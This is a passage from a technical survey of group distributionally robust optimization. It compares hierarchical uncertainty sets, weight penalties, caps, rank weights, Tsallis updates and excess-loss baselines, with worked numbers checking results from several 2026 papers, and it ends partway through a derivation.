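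Jo and colleagues keep the groups coarse and let the adversary alter the examples slightly. They measure the alterations with a Wasserstein distance, which is the least distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The usual version, $W_1$, averages the distance over all the probability, moved or not, but they use $W_\infty$, which is the longest distance that any of it moves. In a group of 100 examples, a $W_1$ limit of 0.1 would let the adversary move one example by 10 and leave the rest alone, whereas a $W_\infty$ limit of 0.1 prevents any example from moving by more than 0.1.

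Their hierarchical uncertainty set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_g Q_g$ in which the group weights $q$ are free and each $Q_g$ lies within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon_g$ of the training distribution of group $g$. They measure distance between the features in the network's last hidden layer and forbid any change of label. Training then minimises

$$\max_q \sum_g q_g \,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\; \max_{\|z' - z_i\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(z', y_i),$$

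where $z_i$ are the features of example $i$. This is an upper bound on the exact worst case, because some feature vectors within the radius may not correspond to any real image. At each step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that raises the loss, pulls them back if they have gone further than $\epsilon_g$, and then updates the group weights and the model as usual.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the makeup of the smallest group between training and testing. In the shifted Waterbirds data, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing. In the shifted CelebA data, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

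| Data set | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8 | 72.1 |

On CelebA, group DRO lost almost 30 points under the glasses shift. The hierarchical set recovered about 12 of those points but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Without the shift, the two methods performed almost equally well.

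Surprisingly, both methods did better on the shifted Waterbirds data than on the original. This is because the original labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, an error that the shifted version corrects. With the labels corrected but no shift, group DRO reached 94.1% and the hierarchical set 95.1%. Even this standard benchmark, with only four groups, therefore has enough wrong labels to change worst-group accuracy by several points, though part of the change may come from scoring against corrected test labels.

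The hierarchical set avoids most of the pessimism of example-level reweighting because every example keeps its share $1/n_g$ of the group's weight. An f-divergence ball inside each group would let the adversary concentrate weight on the mislabelled examples. Jo and colleagues rejected it for another reason. It can only reweight images already in the training set, so it could never produce a blond man with glasses.

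Wrong labels still gain some influence. For a logistic loss on a linear last layer with weight vector $v$, the worst move lowers an example's margin by $\epsilon_g\|v\|$. If $\epsilon_g\|v\| = 1$, the loss of a mislabelled example with a margin of $-5$ rises from 5.0 to 6.0, while that of a well-classified example with a margin of $5$ rises by only 0.01. But the increase cannot exceed $\epsilon_g\|v\|$, and averaging over the ordinary examples in the group still dilutes it.

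This protection weakens as the groups shrink. Jo and colleagues set each group's radius to $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ because a small sample represents its population less reliably. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's radius is about eight times the largest group's. With thousands of tiny groups, the same rule would allow the largest alterations in the groups whose average losses are already the noisiest.

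The designer also has to choose $\epsilon$ without seeing the future shift. Jo and colleagues simulate a shift by ordering each group's examples along a single axis of similarity and holding out the top or bottom fifth for validation. For the waterbirds on land, this separated long-beaked birds from short-beaked ones. They also tried an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the whole data set, without group weights, but its worst-group accuracy was much lower at every radius because it cannot make a rare group more common.

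### A penalty on distance instead of a limit

Konti and colleagues combine group weights with $W_1$ uncertainty inside each group. They replace the limit on distance with a price, so that the loss of group $g$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\; \max_{(x',y')} \Big[\ell(\theta; x', y') - \gamma\, c\big((x_i,y_i),(x',y')\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the cost of changing one example into another and $\gamma$ is the price per unit of cost. A high price leaves the data almost unchanged, which gives ordinary group DRO.

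One test of this used the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Three categories of race and two of income gave six groups, ranging from 501 to 30,301 people. The training data had equal numbers at every level of education, while the test data kept the natural proportions. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% with ERM, 3% with Wasserstein DRO without groups, 56.1% with group DRO and 61.3% with the combined method. The combined method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across runs, so its advantage over group DRO is modest. The advantage was larger in a second test, which varied the share of highly educated people from 10% to 90%, with roughly 60% for the combined method and 40–45% for group DRO.

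Each example again keeps its share of the group's weight, but the formula doesn't limit how far one example can move. It also allows the adversary to change a label unless the designer sets an infinite penalty for doing so, as Jo and colleagues do. The best result used a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001, which can hardly have restrained the adversary. The limit of 100 small gradient steps per example probably restrained it more. Accuracy was similar across a wide range of coefficients, which Konti and colleagues present as a practical advantage, but this also makes it hard to tell how much the penalty contributes.

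### Three kinds of shift in preference data

*TPO* applies the same approach to language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. DPO increases a margin $M$, which measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response than a reference model does. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$.

The adversary can make three changes, each with its own limit. It can shift weight between groups, make small changes to the numerical representation of a prompt, and reverse a preference with probability up to $\rho$. The last of these has a simple solution. The worst-case loss is

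$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho\,\max(M, 0),$$

and for $\rho$ below one half it is smallest at $M = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the ideal margin is about 2.9, whereas ordinary DPO always gains from a larger one.

The limit on reversals applies to each pair separately, so the adversary cannot concentrate its reversals on a few chosen pairs and reverse them completely. The finite margin also helps indirectly with wrong labels. If the model treats a wrongly labelled pair like the correctly labelled pairs around it, the margin on that pair is about $-2.9$ and its loss is about 3.0, whereas with ordinary DPO the loss would keep growing as the model became more confident. In a test that deliberately reversed 10% to 40% of the training preferences, this part of *TPO* generally did better than DPO. A method designed for random errors did better still when the reversals were random, but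 *TPO* did best when an attacker reversed many of the clearest preferences.

The main experiment used short texts expressing emotions, which a clustering algorithm sorted into six groups. Each group made up between 3% and 40% of the training data and an equal share of the test data. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, accuracy in the worst group was 76.2% with DPO, 76.8% with group reweighting alone, 80.4% with prompt changes alone and 81.7% with all three components. Most of the benefit therefore came from robustness within groups. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the full method improved on DPO by less than 0.1 points. Across four models, the average gain in worst-group accuracy over four kinds of shift ranged from 0.5 to 4.7 points.

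Group reweighting may have done so little partly because *TPO* restricts the total weight that can move between groups. The largest limit in its search was 20%, but going from the training proportions to equal shares requires moving 32%, so the test mixture lay outside the uncertainty set.

The same limit would be too loose for very fine groups, because the adversary can move the whole 20% to one group. That raises the smallest of the six groups from 3% to 23%, about eight times its ordinary weight. A group with 0.1% of the data could receive about 200 times its ordinary weight. The theory behind *TPO* also supports using larger groups. Its bound on the error in the model's parameters is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so the bound doubles if that group is one-sixteenth as large.

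None of these three methods has been tested with hundreds of groups. Their experiments used four or six, and the results support coarse groups with some flexibility inside them more than they support fine groups.

### More groups need more samples

Fine groups also make training more expensive. For convex losses, Soma and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of their model exceeds the lowest achievable by at most

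$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(G^2D^2 + 4M^2 m)}{T}}$$

on average, where $m$ is the number of groups and $T$ the number of samples drawn during training. Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $G$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the parameters, and $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. When the group term dominates, the error grows as $\sqrt{m/T}$. The earlier bound by Sagawa and colleagues grows as $m/\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The improvement comes from drawing groups according to the adversary's current weights, with a matching correction to the loss estimates, instead of drawing them uniformly.

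Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, $GD = 1$, and the designer accepts an error of 0.05. Under the bound, the required sample size is then about 320,000 with 100 groups and 3.2 million with 1,000. Under the earlier bound, the same increase in groups would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. The number of groups matters less if the model is hard to train for other reasons. With $GD = 100$, going from 100 groups to 1,000 raises the requirement by only 35%.

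In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to the number of groups, $m$. In the proof, the learner chooses a number between 0 and 1. As that number rises, one group's loss rises slightly and the losses of all the others fall slightly, but coin-flip noise hides the differences. The best choice is one half, unless one of the other groups has a slightly higher loss than the rest, in which case the best choice is 1. The learner has to find out from samples whether such a group exists. With $T$ samples, at least one of the other groups gets no more than $T/(m-1)$. Detecting a difference of size $\delta$ in that group takes about $1/\delta^2$ samples, so the learner needs about $m/\delta^2$ in total.

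Real groups may be easier to tell apart. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that, whatever the parameters, at most $\beta$ groups have losses at least $\lambda$ above all the others. Their algorithm takes an initial sample from every group and then draws only from groups that could plausibly be the worst. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

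$$\frac{m\,d}{\lambda^2} + \frac{G^2D^2 + \beta}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with $d$ parameters. For 1,000 groups, $\beta = 10$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the group term falls from 10 million to 100,000. The initial sample adds 25,000 per parameter, however, which cancels the saving for a model with more than about 400 parameters. A second version of the algorithm removes the dependence on $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found such gaps near the best model and needed far fewer samples than with earlier algorithms.

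Very fine groups may not have a useful gap between their losses, since a thousand losses between 0 and 1 tend to lie close together. A gap is most likely when a few contaminated groups have much higher losses than the rest. The algorithm would then need many fewer samples, but the model it reached would be over-pessimistic.

These results are about the number of examples drawn during training. If the data set is fixed, drawing the same examples repeatedly can give a more accurate solution to the training problem, but it does not make the average loss of a ten-example group more reliable.

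### Setting a minimum group size

The noise in a group's mean gives the designer a practical lower limit on group size. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in loss that would justify giving a group more weight. By the earlier estimate of sampling noise, the largest chance deviation among $m$ groups of $n$ examples stays below $\Delta$ if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2\sigma^2 \log m}{\Delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\sigma = 1$, a tolerance of 0.3 allows 98 groups of about 102 examples. A tolerance of 0.1 allows only 17 groups of about 588. The procedure is then as follows:

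1. Train a model with ERM and measure $\sigma$ within the candidate groups on held-out data. Training losses would make it look too small if the model has memorised some examples.
2. Choose $\Delta$ and calculate the minimum size.
3. Check that the minimum size also dilutes wrong labels. If each adds 4.8 to an example's loss, as in the earlier data set of 1,000 examples, a group of 102 needs seven of them before its mean rises by more than 0.3.
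4. Merge each group below the minimum with the most similar group of the same class. A single "other" group for all the leftovers would be a mistake, since it would collect the outliers in one place.
5. Train with the chosen number of groups, with half as many and with twice as many, using several random seeds for each.

Merging groups can hide a minority that the designer already knows is important. For such a group, the designer would do better to collect more data, or at least to keep measuring its accuracy separately.

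The three settings in step 5 need the same evaluation groups, ideally ones that someone has checked by hand. Otherwise the comparison favours coarse groups, because splitting a group can never lower the highest average loss. If doubling the number of groups improves accuracy in the worst evaluation group, the original groups were probably too coarse to show a failure. If halving the number gives accuracy at least as good as the original, the coarser groups are the safer choice. By this test, five clusters per class would have been about right for the digit data in the GEORGE experiments.

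## Penalising or capping the group weights

A group that is large enough by this test can still contain many wrong labels, and the adversary may then put all its weight on that group. The designer can limit the damage by penalising unequal weights or capping each weight. Both methods use only the losses, so neither can distinguish a mislabelled group from a neglected minority.

### The weight penalty

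Let $u_g$ be the reference weight of group $g$. With a penalty, the adversary solves

$$\max_q \; \sum_g q_g L_g - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) = \sum_g q_g \log\frac{q_g}{u_g},$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is the price of moving away from the reference weights. To find the solution, define

$$p_g = \frac{u_g\, e^{L_g/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_h u_h\, e^{L_h/\lambda}.$$

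Taking logarithms gives $L_g = \lambda \log(p_g/u_g) + \lambda \log Z$. Substituting this for $L_g$ turns the adversary's objective into

$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. The adversary's best weights are therefore $p_g$, which are proportional to $u_g e^{L_g/\lambda}$, and the model minimises

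$$\lambda \log \sum_g u_g\, e^{L_g/\lambda}.$$

The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ has the same units as the loss. If one group's loss is higher than another's by $\lambda$, the ratio of its weight to its reference weight is about 2.7 times the other group's ratio. If the difference is $3\lambda$, the ratio is about 20 times the other group's.

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the objective approaches the loss of the worst group. It is never higher than that loss, and never lower by more than $\lambda \log(1/u_g)$, where $g$ is the worst group. When $\lambda$ is large, the objective is close to

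$$\sum_g u_g L_g + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_u(L)}{2\lambda},$$

the average loss under the reference weights plus a small charge for differences between groups.

Restricting the group weights to a KL ball around the reference weights gives the same exponential form as a KL penalty, but the effective penalty coefficient changes during training. The worst-case weights normally lie on the boundary of the ball, even if the group losses differ by only 0.01. With a fixed coefficient $\lambda$, the weights return to the reference weights as the losses become equal, but the designer has to adjust $\lambda$ whenever the scale of the loss changes, for example from an average per word to a total per sentence.

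The penalty also removes the long memory of the usual training loop, which charges the adversary only for moving away from its weights in the previous round. With both charges, the update is

$$q_g \;\propto\; \big(q_g^{\text{previous}}\big)^{\kappa}\, u_g^{\,1-\kappa}\, e^{\kappa\eta L_g}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{1+\eta\lambda}.$$

A difference in loss from $T$ rounds ago now counts $\kappa^T$ times as much as a new one. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, its influence halves about every seven rounds. The effect of a brief rise in one domain's loss on that domain's weight would therefore fade instead of lasting until the end of training.

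### Choosing the reference weights

With very fine groups, it matters a great deal whether the reference weights are uniform or proportional to group size. Suppose first that $u_g = n_g/N$, and that the designer splits a group into subgroups. Each subgroup takes its share of the old reference weight, and because the exponential function is convex,

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n_g}\, e^{L_{g_j}/\lambda} \;\ge\; e^{L_g/\lambda}.$$

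The two sides are equal if the subgroups have the same mean loss. Splitting a group therefore raises the objective only to the extent that the subgroups' mean losses differ.

Uniform reference weights don't have this property, because a group that the designer splits into ten parts gets ten shares instead of one. In the earlier data set, the minority has 100 examples with a mean loss of 1.0, and the majority has 900 with a mean loss of 0.253. With uniform reference weights and $\lambda = 1$, the minority gets 68% of the weight. If every example's loss stays the same but the designer splits the majority into nine parts with equal mean losses, the minority's share falls to 19%. If the designer instead splits the minority into ten equal parts, its share rises to 95%.

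Uniform weights make sense when the groups are units that should count equally, such as hospitals. When an algorithm creates the groups, their number is largely arbitrary, and weights proportional to size are safer.

### Wrong labels under a penalty

The table uses the same data set, in which ten majority examples have wrong labels and a loss of 5.0, to show how much the penalty helps as the groups become finer. It gives the shares of the total weight on the minority and on the ten wrongly labelled examples when the reference weights are proportional to group size. For the groups of ten and five, it assumes that no group mixes majority and minority examples or contains more than one wrong label.

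| Groups | Minority, $\lambda=1$ | Wrong labels, $\lambda=1$ | Minority, $\lambda=0.2$ | Wrong labels, $\lambda=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two true groups | 19% | 0.9% | 82% | 0.2% |
| Groups of ten | 19% | 1.4% | 74% | 1.5% |
| Groups of five | 18% | 2.2% | 44% | 9.8% |
| Single examples | 10% | 52% | 0% | 100% |

With the two true groups, lowering the penalty $\lambda$ gives the minority more weight. When each example is its own group, lowering it mainly gives more weight to mislabelled examples. No value of $\lambda$ then gives the minority more than about 13% of the weight, compared with its 10% share of the data. If $\lambda$ is low, almost all the weight goes to the mislabelled examples, and if it is high, all the weights stay near their reference values. The weights grow exponentially with the loss, so any $\lambda$ that raises the weight of minority examples with a loss of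 1.0 raises the weight of mislabelled examples with a loss of 5.0 much more.

A chi-square penalty reacts less strongly to extreme losses. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, allow either kind in their theory. With a chi-square penalty, the weights are

$$q_g = u_g\left(1 + \frac{L_g - \bar L}{2\lambda}\right), \qquad \bar L = \sum_h u_h L_h,$$

as long as none of them is negative. They grow in proportion to the loss instead of exponentially. With single examples and $\lambda = 0.2$, the minority gets 27% of the weight and the wrong labels 13%. At the best price for the minority, about 0.064, it gets 62%, but the wrong labels still have almost all the rest.

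The penalty also reduces the effect of chance differences between groups' losses. Suppose 10,000 examples are split into 1,000 equally hard groups of ten, and the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1. By the earlier estimate, the highest group mean loss is about 1.03 too high. Without a penalty, that group gets all the weight. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets about 2.7 times its reference weight, or 0.27% of the total, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ it gets about 50 times, or 5%.

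### Caps and rank-based weights

Capping each group's weight gives CVaR over groups. If no group may have more than $1/k$ of the weight, the objective is the average loss of the worst $k$ groups. Soma and colleagues propose this objective for data with a few outlier groups. If $b < k$ outlier groups have the highest losses, they get only $b/k$ of the weight, and the rest goes to the next-worst groups.

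In the 1,000-example data set, a cap can do much better than a KL penalty. When each example is its own group and $k = 110$, the minority gets 91% of the weight and the wrong labels get 9%. The cap works better because a group's weight does not depend on how far its loss is above the cutoff, so a wrong label with a loss of 50 would get no more weight than one with a loss of 5.

The result depends on choosing $k$ well. A small $k$ favours the wrong labels, as a small $\alpha$ did earlier, and with $k = 500$ the minority gets only 20%. A cap also fails if there are enough bad examples to fill it. This probably happened in the earlier language-modelling experiment, where the adversary could choose any fifth of the sentences and the model became much worse.

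Like uniform reference weights, a fixed $k$ is sensitive to splitting. If the designer splits every group in half and keeps the same $k$, the worst $k$ groups cover half as much data, so $k$ has to double to cover the same amount. For groups of unequal size, a cap proportional to size avoids this problem.

Soma and colleagues also propose a more general objective, which gives each group a weight according to its rank. The designer fixes weights $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_m$ that sum to one and minimises

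$$\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i L_i^{\downarrow},$$

where $L_i^{\downarrow}$ is the $i$-th highest group loss. Group DRO puts all the weight on the first rank, and a cap spreads it evenly over the first $k$. If each rank has far more weight than the next, the objective approximates a fairness rule that minimises the worst group's loss first, then the second-worst group's, and so on. That rule would be a poor choice for very fine groups, because it puts the outliers first.

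A gentler choice for four groups would be weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This is the same as giving 10% weight to the worst group's loss, 20% to the average of the worst two, 30% to the average of the worst three and 40% to the overall average. Rank weights can therefore combine several values of $k$ when the designer does not know how many groups are outliers. Like caps, they do not depend on the size of an extreme loss.

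Methods with similar names can have the opposite effect. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes an existing method, TopK-Group DRO, that averages only the $k$ highest losses in each group and then trains on the group with the highest average. This leaves out the ordinary examples that would dilute the effect of a wrong label. With the two true groups in the 1,000-example data set and $k = 10$, the majority's score would be 5.0, entirely from wrong labels, and the minority's would be 1.0.

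### Minimum weights

A minimum weight protects the groups that the adversary neglects. The simplest version mixes the adversary's weights with the reference weights,

$$q_g' = (1-c)\,q_g + c\,u_g,$$

so that no group falls below a fraction $c$ of its reference weight. DoReMi, a method for choosing the mixture of text for pretraining, smooths its weights in this way. The objective becomes $(1-c)$ times the worst group's loss plus $c$ times the average loss. A small $c$ keeps every group in training but hardly limits the worst one. With $c = 0.1$, a single mislabelled example in a group of its own could still have 90% of the weight.

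*STaR-DRO* combines a minimum with a maximum. It does not use the adversary's weights directly in training but converts them into multipliers for the loss. With $G$ groups, the multiplier is

$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left[\frac{G q_g - 1}{G-1}\right]_{[0,1]}^{\gamma},$$

where the bracket sets negative values to zero. A group with no more than an equal share of the adversary's weight has a multiplier of 1, and a group with all the weight has the ceiling $U$. At the default settings, $U = 15$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, one of nine groups with a quarter of the weight has a multiplier of about 4.5.

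The paper's claim that this method emphasises hard groups without reducing the weight of easy ones is only partly true. The training loss is divided by the sum of the multipliers, so raising a hard group's multiplier reduces an easy group's share of the loss. But an example from an easy group always has at least $1/U$ of the weight of an example from the hardest group.

The formula also becomes milder as the number of groups grows. A group with twice its equal share has a multiplier of 3.9 if there are nine groups, but 1.08 if there are 1,000. This helps guard against tiny outlier groups, but it would also weaken the response to a tiny group that really needs help.

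### Smoothing the losses over time

To steady the loss estimates from small batches, *STaR-DRO* replaces each new estimate $\hat L_g$ with a moving average,

$$L_g \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,L_g + \rho\,\hat L_g.$$

During training, $\rho$ falls from 0.3 to 0.03. If the batches are independent and the true loss is steady, the final setting reduces the standard deviation of the estimate to about an eighth of its original value.

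Smoothing removes only the noise from sampling batches. If a group contains ten examples, the moving average approaches the mean loss of those ten, however unrepresentative they are. Smoothing doesn't help with wrong labels either, because the mislabelled examples' losses stay high from one batch to the next.

*STaR-DRO* can also give a common group more weight just because it appears more often. It stores the average loss of groups that are missing from a batch, but enters zero for them when it updates the adversary's weights. It divides the losses of the groups that are present by their average, so their signals are typically around one. The two categories with the most weight at the default settings were also the two most common. They may also have been hard, but the update cannot separate difficulty from frequency.

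The bias would be worse with thousands of tiny groups, since most would be missing from any one batch. One remedy is to use the stored loss for every group. Soma and colleagues instead draw one group at a time and divide its loss by the probability of drawing it. The resulting estimates are correct on average, but noisy for rarely drawn groups.

### Tsallis-type updates

The usual loop multiplies weights by exponentials because it uses a KL divergence to measure the distance from the previous weights. Other divergences give different updates. The Tsallis family of divergences has a parameter called the order, and order 1 gives the KL divergence.

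Suppose two groups start with equal weights, one always has a loss 1.0 higher than the other, and the step size is 0.1. With the usual update, the easier group has 0.7% of the weight after 50 rounds and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ after 500. With order one half, which Soma and colleagues use in one of their algorithms, it has 2.8% after 50 rounds and 0.04% after 500. Its weight shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of rounds instead of exponentially, and never reaches zero.

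This helps an algorithm that draws groups according to the adversary's weights, because the algorithm keeps checking the groups that currently look easy. This also removes a factor of $\sqrt{\log m}$ from the part of the error bound that depends on the number of groups $m$.

*STaR-DRO* goes in the other direction, with orders slightly above 1. Its update for order $\alpha$ is

$$q_g \leftarrow \Big[\,q_g^{\,\alpha-1} + (\alpha-1)\,\eta\, a_g - \tau\,\Big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

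where $a_g$ is the group's loss relative to the batch average and $\tau$ is the number that makes the new weights sum to one. The subscript $+$ means that negative values become zero, so some groups can have exactly no weight. At order 2, the easier of the two groups above would reach zero after only ten rounds. (A step size of 0.1 does not mean quite the same thing for each order, so these comparisons are only rough.)

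None of these updates changes the objective. Each penalises the adversary only for moving away from its previous weights, so if one group stays the worst, it eventually gets nearly all the weight. *STaR-DRO* avoids this at its default settings by taking small steps during a short training run. It recommends making $(\alpha-1)\eta$ inversely proportional to the number of groups, so the value of 0.0003 that worked for nine groups would become 0.000003 for 900.

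### Tests of the penalty

Three studies from 2026 trained with a KL penalty and four to eight groups. The clearest collapse occurred in speech pretraining. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in masked stretches of audio by predicting a discrete label for each moment of sound. The labels come from a codebook, a fixed random table with 1,024 entries. Some codebooks give better training tasks than others, so Khan and colleagues used four and treated each as a group.

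They trained on about 8,100 hours of speech in five languages and then fine-tuned the model for each language separately. Without the penalty, the adversary put all its weight on one codebook, which had a loss of 3.35, although the next-highest loss was 3.31. With the penalty, the weights at one point in training ranged from 23% to 28%. These weights match $e^{L_g/\lambda}$, scaled to sum to one, almost exactly at $\lambda = 1$.

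The table gives the word error rate, averaged over the five languages.

| Training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 10.4% |
| One codebook | 9.3% |
| Four codebooks, equal weights | 8.9% |
| Four codebooks, no penalty | 9.1% |
| Four codebooks, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 8.6% |
| Four codebooks, $\lambda = 1$ | 8.4% |
| Four codebooks, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 8.6% |

All three penalised versions did better than equal weights, and full concentration did slightly worse. But weights of 23% to 28% are close to equal, so an improvement of half a point is surprisingly large. Half of that improvement came from Portuguese, which had the least data. Repeated runs would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

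The experiment does not test fine groups or outliers. All four codebooks label the same audio, so no group is small. A high loss may be a good sign here, because Khan and colleagues suggest that harder codebooks use more of their entries.

In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty in two chest-scan tasks. The first task was detecting COVID-19, with 1,222 training scans grouped by hospital into four groups. The second had 734 training scans, and its eight groups were the combinations of two sexes and four diagnoses. The scores below are F1 averaged over the hospitals in the first task and over the two sexes in the second.

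| Penalty strength | COVID-19 task | Four diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 | 0.804 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.759 |
| 0.3 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| 1.0 | – | 0.787 |

Johnny and colleagues conclude that 0.5 balances protection of the worst group against average performance, but the paper's equations do not support this. The update for the group weights has no penalty term. The penalty appears only in the model's loss, and it depends on the group weights rather than the model's parameters, so its gradient with respect to those parameters is zero. With these equations, the penalty could matter only indirectly, for example by changing when training stops.

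If the code follows the equations, the differences in the table are mostly due to chance. That would explain why the COVID-19 score falls sharply at 0.3 and is highest at 0.5. It would also mean the score can vary by about 0.1 between runs, much more than the gain of 0.008 over the best method without group DRO.

The study also has the problem of missing groups. The rarest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans. With eight scans per batch, it would appear in about one batch in twenty, and its weight would shrink relative to those of the other groups whenever it was absent.

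### A penalty with noisy labels

Cao and colleagues prove one of the few guarantees for group DRO with a non-convex loss and arbitrary label noise. Their model is a single neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Under conditions on the distribution of the inputs, their algorithm finds parameters $\hat w$ with

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|^2 \le C\cdot \mathrm{OPT}_{\max} + \varepsilon.$$

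Here $w^*$ is the solution of the penalised problem, $\mathrm{OPT}_{\max}$ is its loss on its worst group, and $C$ is a constant.

The penalty is optional, but it can make the problem much faster to solve. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the algorithm needs about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon$ steps without a penalty and at most $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\sqrt{\lambda}$ with one. For 1,000 groups, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, these formulas give about 3,200 steps without the penalty and five with it. With the penalty, the number of steps doesn't grow with the number of groups, although each step still uses data from all of them.

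The guarantee is less helpful against over-pessimism, because one tiny group of mislabelled examples makes $\mathrm{OPT}_{\max}$ large and the bound loose for the whole model, even if the penalty keeps that group's weight low. Cao and colleagues list as future work a bound based on the penalised objective instead of the worst group.

They also tried a version of the algorithm on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a language model made by removing parts of a larger one. They continued its pretraining on text from six domains, with uniform reference weights. The baseline was the model's usual reweighting rule, which is based on DoReMi. After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.9% with the new rule and 48.9% with the baseline.

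About two-thirds of this gain came from BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 63.6%. On the other ten tasks, the average gain was 0.3 points; accuracy rose on five, fell on four and did not change on one. The new rule also added extrapolation, which continues the most recent change in the weights a little further, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Average accuracy on these tasks also does not show whether the worst domain improved. Cao and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

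### Finer groups in clinical messages

*STaR-DRO* is the only one of the four studies that varied how fine the groups were. Its main experiments used the nine main categories of its clinical messages as groups, but the messages also have 38 subcategories. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method when training a Llama model with three billion parameters. Each value is the change in F1 score relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

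| Method | Main categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Standard group DRO | −2.11 | −1.35 |
| Full *STaR-DRO* | +1.13 | +1.13 |
| Without the limited multipliers | −0.55 | +0.14 |
| Without the moving average | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Without dividing by the batch average | +0.27 | +1.03 |

The limited multipliers and the moving average seem to matter most. No version replaces only the Tsallis update with the usual one, so the table cannot show whether the Tsallis update helps. It may have made little difference, since all nine groups kept some weight at the default settings and its ability to set weights to exactly zero was hardly used.

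The gains are also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. It reports improvements on all four Llama models, but on the smallest, the F1 score for main categories was slightly lower with STaR-DRO (77.78) than with ordinary fine-tuning (77.86).

The next table shows what happened to the three-billion-parameter model when the groups became finer.

| Groups | Main categories | Subcategories |
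|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 78.85 | 64.90 |
| 9 main categories | 79.98 | 66.03 |
| 38 subcategories | 79.14 | 66.12 |
| Pairs of category and subcategory | 79.20 | 65.43 |
| The same pairs, split by number of annotations | 78.82 | 65.38 |

With the finest groups, the gain on main categories disappeared and the gain on subcategories fell by more than half. *STaR-DRO* describes the method as robust to the choice of groups. Scores differed by little more than a point across those choices, but the method's whole gain over ordinary fine-tuning was also only about a point.

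Some of these groups were tiny, with only two annotations in the rarest subcategory. The model still did no worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, which is mildly encouraging. The limited multipliers may be the reason, since they become weaker as the number of groups grows. However, the paper does not report results for standard group DRO on the finer groups, so it is unclear how much that method would have hurt performance.

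## Measuring loss against what is achievable

Penalties and caps limit how far the adversary can move, but it still moves towards whichever group has the highest loss. Some groups have a high loss because the model has neglected them, and others because no model could predict them well. Excess loss, which is the model's loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on the same data, is meant to separate these cases. This works only if the estimate is accurate, which is hardest to achieve for small groups.

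### News and restaurant reviews

Suppose a language model has the following average losses per word.

| Domain | Current loss | Lowest achievable loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Restaurant reviews | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Using raw loss puts more weight on news, where the model has almost nothing left to learn, while using excess loss puts more weight on reviews. If the two domains start with equal weight and these losses don't change, fifty rounds of the usual loop with a step size of 0.1 give news 99% of the weight under raw loss and reviews 97% under excess loss.

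Using raw loss also leaves the reviews unprotected. The loss on news can never fall below 3.9, so the worst-group loss can't either, and the loss on reviews could rise from 3.0 to 3.9 (a perplexity increase from 20 to 49) without affecting the objective. This can happen even if the data contains no wrong labels or garbled sentences.

### The baseline in topic CVaR

Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with their topic-based method and corrected it by subtracting a baseline. Let $p_z$ be the true distribution of sentences in topic $z$, and $p_\theta$ the model's distribution. The average loss on the topic splits into two parts:

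$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_z}[-\log p_\theta(x)] \;=\; H(p_z) + \mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

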